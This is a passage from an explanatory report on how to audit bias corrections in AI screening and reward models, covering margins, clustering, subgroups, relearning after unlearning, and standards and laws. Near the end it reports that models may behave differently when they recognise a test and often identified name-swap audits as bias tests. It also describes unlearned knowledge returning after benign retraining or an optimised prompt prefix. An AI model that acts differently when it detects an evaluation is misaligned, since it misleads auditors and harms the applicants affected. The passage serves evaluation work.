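Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took their margins from the effects an earlier study reported. Five current models judged applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that were identical except for the names. When the models rated job applicants from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names. The equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than 0.084, just inside the margin of 0.090. But the 95 per cent interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, excluded zero before any correction for multiple tests. Both results can be right, because an effect can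 be real and still smaller than the margin. Someone who would object to an effect half the size of the published one needs a stricter margin.

*Relative Bias* (2025) sets its margin as a multiple of the standard deviation of the comparison models' average bias scores. This is useful for finding a model that stands out, but it is a poor standard for removal, because the margin widens as the comparison models differ more in bias, and a model that shares their common bias passes.

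Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, does. For GPT-5.4-mini's racial gap, that margin would be about 0.43 points. Readers can then apply their own standard, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still needs a limit chosen beforehand.

### What clustering changes

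The formula for the interval assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs came from 6,006 job postings, with four pairs each, and pairs from the same posting may react to a name in similar ways. If k pairs share a posting and their results have a correlation of ρ, the interval widens by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When k = 4, the worst case is ρ = 1, where the four pairs provide no more information than one. The interval then doubles from ±0.15 to ±0.30 points, which is still narrow enough for a margin of 0.5. Gao and colleagues allowed for clustering by repeatedly resampling whole postings. For GPT-5.4-mini this made almost no difference, which suggests the correlation was close to zero.

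A few large clusters widen the interval much more. If an auditor builds the 24,024 pairs from only 12 résumés, adding 2,002 pairs of names to each, even a correlation of 0.01 widens the interval to ±0.69 points, and the audit fails. Running more names through the same 12 résumés would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 base profiles for each kind of decision. They adjusted for this in their analysis and checked the results with each profile left out in turn, but acknowledge that having so few profiles limits how far the results generalise.

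### New pairs and a working instrument

If a developer tries 20 versions of a correction and keeps the one with the smallest effect on the audit pairs, part of that small effect is luck. The final audit should therefore use names and résumés that played no part in the choice. The developer should also fix the prompts and the scoring rule in advance. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting a model's final answer from the same text raised measured accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

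If the correction involves further training, the comparison should include a model given the same amount of ordinary training, as in Görge and colleagues' experiments.

An audit can also find no effect because its test can't detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates with the same profile and different names, allowing ties, and the models tied all four every time. The models also tied them every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show whether race affects the rankings. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on candidates whose qualifications also varied, balanced so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality.

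They also planted known disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second result was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A bias audit could do the same by changing a known share of the model's answers. If the analysis misses a planted effect as large as the margin, the audit is not sensitive enough.

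### Subgroups and correction strengths

The auditor should name the subgroups before seeing the results. If every subgroup has to pass, the auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because each extra test makes a false pass less likely. Requiring every subgroup to pass takes more data, however. With 24,000 pairs split among 20 job types and a change rate of 2 per cent, each type has an interval of ±0.67 points, so none could pass a margin of 0.5 points. Such a result is inconclusive, unlike one where the whole interval lies outside the margin.

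Testing a correction at several strengths shows whether the chosen strength overshoots. For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues also recommend tracking the true quality of answers at partial strengths. If quality rises at half strength and falls at full strength, the correction is probably too strong. If it falls at every strength, the correction is more likely removing something useful.

A claim about a method also needs several training runs, because one run may be lucky. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same models, and in five of eight comparisons a different random sample of calibration data could change which method did better.

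### Labels, indirect cues and accuracy

Where each example has a correct label, the developer should report accuracy separately for examples where the cue agrees with the label and examples where it disagrees. If only the second accuracy is reported, models that have reversed their bias can score best, as happened on VQA-CP. The two accuracies can also differ because one group of examples is harder, so a counterfactual audit is still the better test of the dependency's direction.

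Rewording the question is an easy way to look for a hidden dependency. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) calls a bias "deep" if it remains after rewording and "shallow" if it disappears. Fine-tuning the model Olmo-3-7B-SFT to give more varied answers cut the share of prompts with a shallow bias by 10.3 percentage points, but the share with a deep bias by only 4.5. An optimised prompt cut these shares by 5.8 and 1.6 points. Part of the difference may reflect how common each kind of bias was initially. Still, an auditor who tests only one wording can't tell whether a correction removed a deep bias. For a dependency on names, rewording would include replacing the names with indirect cues such as colleges, community organisations and dialect.

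The list of other cues should start with those that correlate most strongly with the suppressed cue in the deployment data. For social biases, Chand and colleagues show why the list should include categories that the correction did not target.

The accuracy check rules out trivial successes, such as a screening model that accepts everyone and so has a signed effect of zero and a change rate of zero. An auditor should also check accuracy within each subgroup, since a correction can make a model consistent but wrong, as happened on some of the multiple-choice questions Ok and colleagues studied.

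### New probes and brief retraining

A newly trained probe may find a cue that the training adversary missed, as Elazar and Goldberg found with tweets. Brief retraining tests whether a dependency that has disappeared from the model's behaviour comes back easily. The auditor fine-tunes the corrected model on data unrelated to the cue, then repeats the counterfactual audit.

Most of the evidence on this comes from *unlearning*, which tries to delete specific knowledge from a language model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. It got 29.9 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, little better than guessing among four options. After further training on five examples from material it was supposed to keep, it got 62.4 per cent, close to its 64.4 per cent before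 unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) likewise found that harmless retraining brought back the target knowledge in most unlearned models. It is less clear whether suppressed biases return as easily, since a bias is a tendency rather than a set of facts.

Retraining can also teach a model the thing the auditor is looking for. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the test questions existed. The questions were about invented authors, and training the model on questions about some of them significantly improved its accuracy on questions about others. The model couldn't have been recalling the answers, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. The same improvement in an unlearned model would look as if forgotten knowledge had returned.

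If a bias returns after brief retraining, a control model helps show whether the correction had only hidden the dependency or the retraining created it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data as the ideal, since harmless fine-tuning should not bring back something the model never learned. For a name bias, the control would be a model trained from the start on balanced data. Suppose the same brief retraining raises the name effect to 2 points in the corrected model but only to 0.1 in the control. The correction then probably hid the dependency. If the effect rises to 2 points in both, the retraining data probably created it.

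Failure to recover the dependency is also weak evidence that it was removed. Feng and colleagues found that recovery usually took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the data used for unlearning, so an auditor who chooses a different format may miss a remaining dependency. The model may also be too damaged to recover anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), two unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after retraining, while other versions regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

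Searching for a prompt that brings back the behaviour has a similar problem, because an auditor who searches long enough for a prompt that produces a name bias may create one. One published attack optimised a prefix of 100 tokens, which can hold about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues calculate that the answers it recovered amount to about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could have contained them. A prefix optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

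### Outputs after optimisation

Developers also need to check a corrected reward model on answers optimised for its scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend either having the reward model pick the best of many answers or using it in a short training run. Developers should then measure the quality of the resulting answers, along with at least their length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend using at least two starting models from different families and reporting the average size of the scores before and after the correction.

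### A worked verdict

Suppose a company corrects a screening model that favoured A names. Before the audit, it sets a margin of ±0.5 points for the signed effect, both overall and separately for engineering and nursing jobs. It also sets a limit of 2.5 per cent for the change rate. It then tests 24,000 new, independent pairs, half for each job type.

| Measure | Before | After | 90 per cent interval after | Result |
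|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed effect, all jobs | +3.0 points | 0.0 points | −0.15 to +0.15 | Pass |
| Change rate, all jobs | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% to 2.1% | Pass |
| Agreement with expert decisions | 81% | 81% | not tested | No visible loss |
| Signed effect, engineering | +4.5 points | +1.5 points | +1.3 to +1.7 | Fail |
| Signed effect, nursing | +1.5 points | −1.5 points | −1.7 to −1.3 | Fail |

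The correction reversed the dependency at full strength in nursing and left a third of it in engineering. Among nursing applications, only the A name got a yes in 30 pairs, and only the B name did in 210. If a report stopped after the third row, the correction would look like a clear success, because the average gap has disappeared, the name changes fewer than half as many decisions as before, and the model is just as accurate.

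The company therefore can't even claim that decisions are neutral on the audited names. It can say that the average gap across an equal mix of these jobs fell from 3 points to less than 0.2. If a hospital used the model and four in five of its openings were for nurses, its average gap would be 0.9 points in favour of B names.

Adjusting the correction's strength won't solve the problem, and testing several strengths shows why. Assume the correction's effect is proportional to its strength, which is currently 1.

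| Strength | Engineering | Nursing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| 0.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| 1 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 |

No single correction strength brings the gap to zero for both job types. The company could use a different strength for each, or retrain the model with name-swapped copies of its examples. Either way, it would need new pairs for the next audit, preferably with a third job type, because it has used these results to choose the correction.

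### Objections

The basic audit takes fairly little compute, since 6,850 pairs require only 13,700 short answers. Training control models from scratch and training chatbots on corrected rewards take much more. To limit the compute, a developer can leave both until the less demanding checks have passed. In the worked example, the developer would never reach them because an earlier check fails.

A harder problem is that no list of cues is complete. Any claim that a model doesn't use a cue is therefore provisional, and the developer should publish the list with it. Comparing outcomes for real applicants with similar qualifications can help. In the earlier sports club example, an auditor who hadn't thought of the club would still see the gap that remained after retraining, and could then look for its cause.

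A probe may detect information that the model never uses, so a successful probe shows only that the model encodes the cue.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to explain in their own words what undisguised comparisons were for, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89 per cent of the time.

### What standards and laws require

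Official requirements cover only some of these checks. The most detailed are in ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies. Its final draft requires organisations to set and justify tolerances before evaluating a system, and to express tolerances for outputs as numbers. It also requires test data separate from the training data, a comparison of performance across groups, and criteria for when to repeat the tests, including consideration of retraining. For generative systems, it recommends changing the demographic group in prompts and tracking the outcome. It warns that corrections can fail or make bias worse.

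That covers the first two checks and parts of several others. But the specification lets the organisation choose the metric and the size of the tolerance, and its main comparison is between groups rather than counterfactual pairs. A company could meet a tolerance for average differences while names still changed many decisions. The document is also a technical specification rather than a standard, as Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* points out.

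In November 2026, the German standards institute DIN issued the English version of a draft European standard, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. It covers bias in data and in models, and is meant for use with the EU's AI Act. It includes bias that the system's provider and deployer do not want according to their own specification, so much may depend on how precisely companies write it.

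New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that these audits measure only disparate impact, meaning differences in outcomes between groups, and only by race and gender. Such a comparison can't establish any of the three claims, because the groups may differ in qualifications and opposite effects may cancel. It could still reveal a gap that an audit of names would miss. The State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of the law was "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

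Colorado has moved away from requiring tests. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law centres on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that developers and deployers no longer have a specific duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and that deployers no longer have to carry out impact assessments.

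Companies can still face claims under older discrimination law. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.
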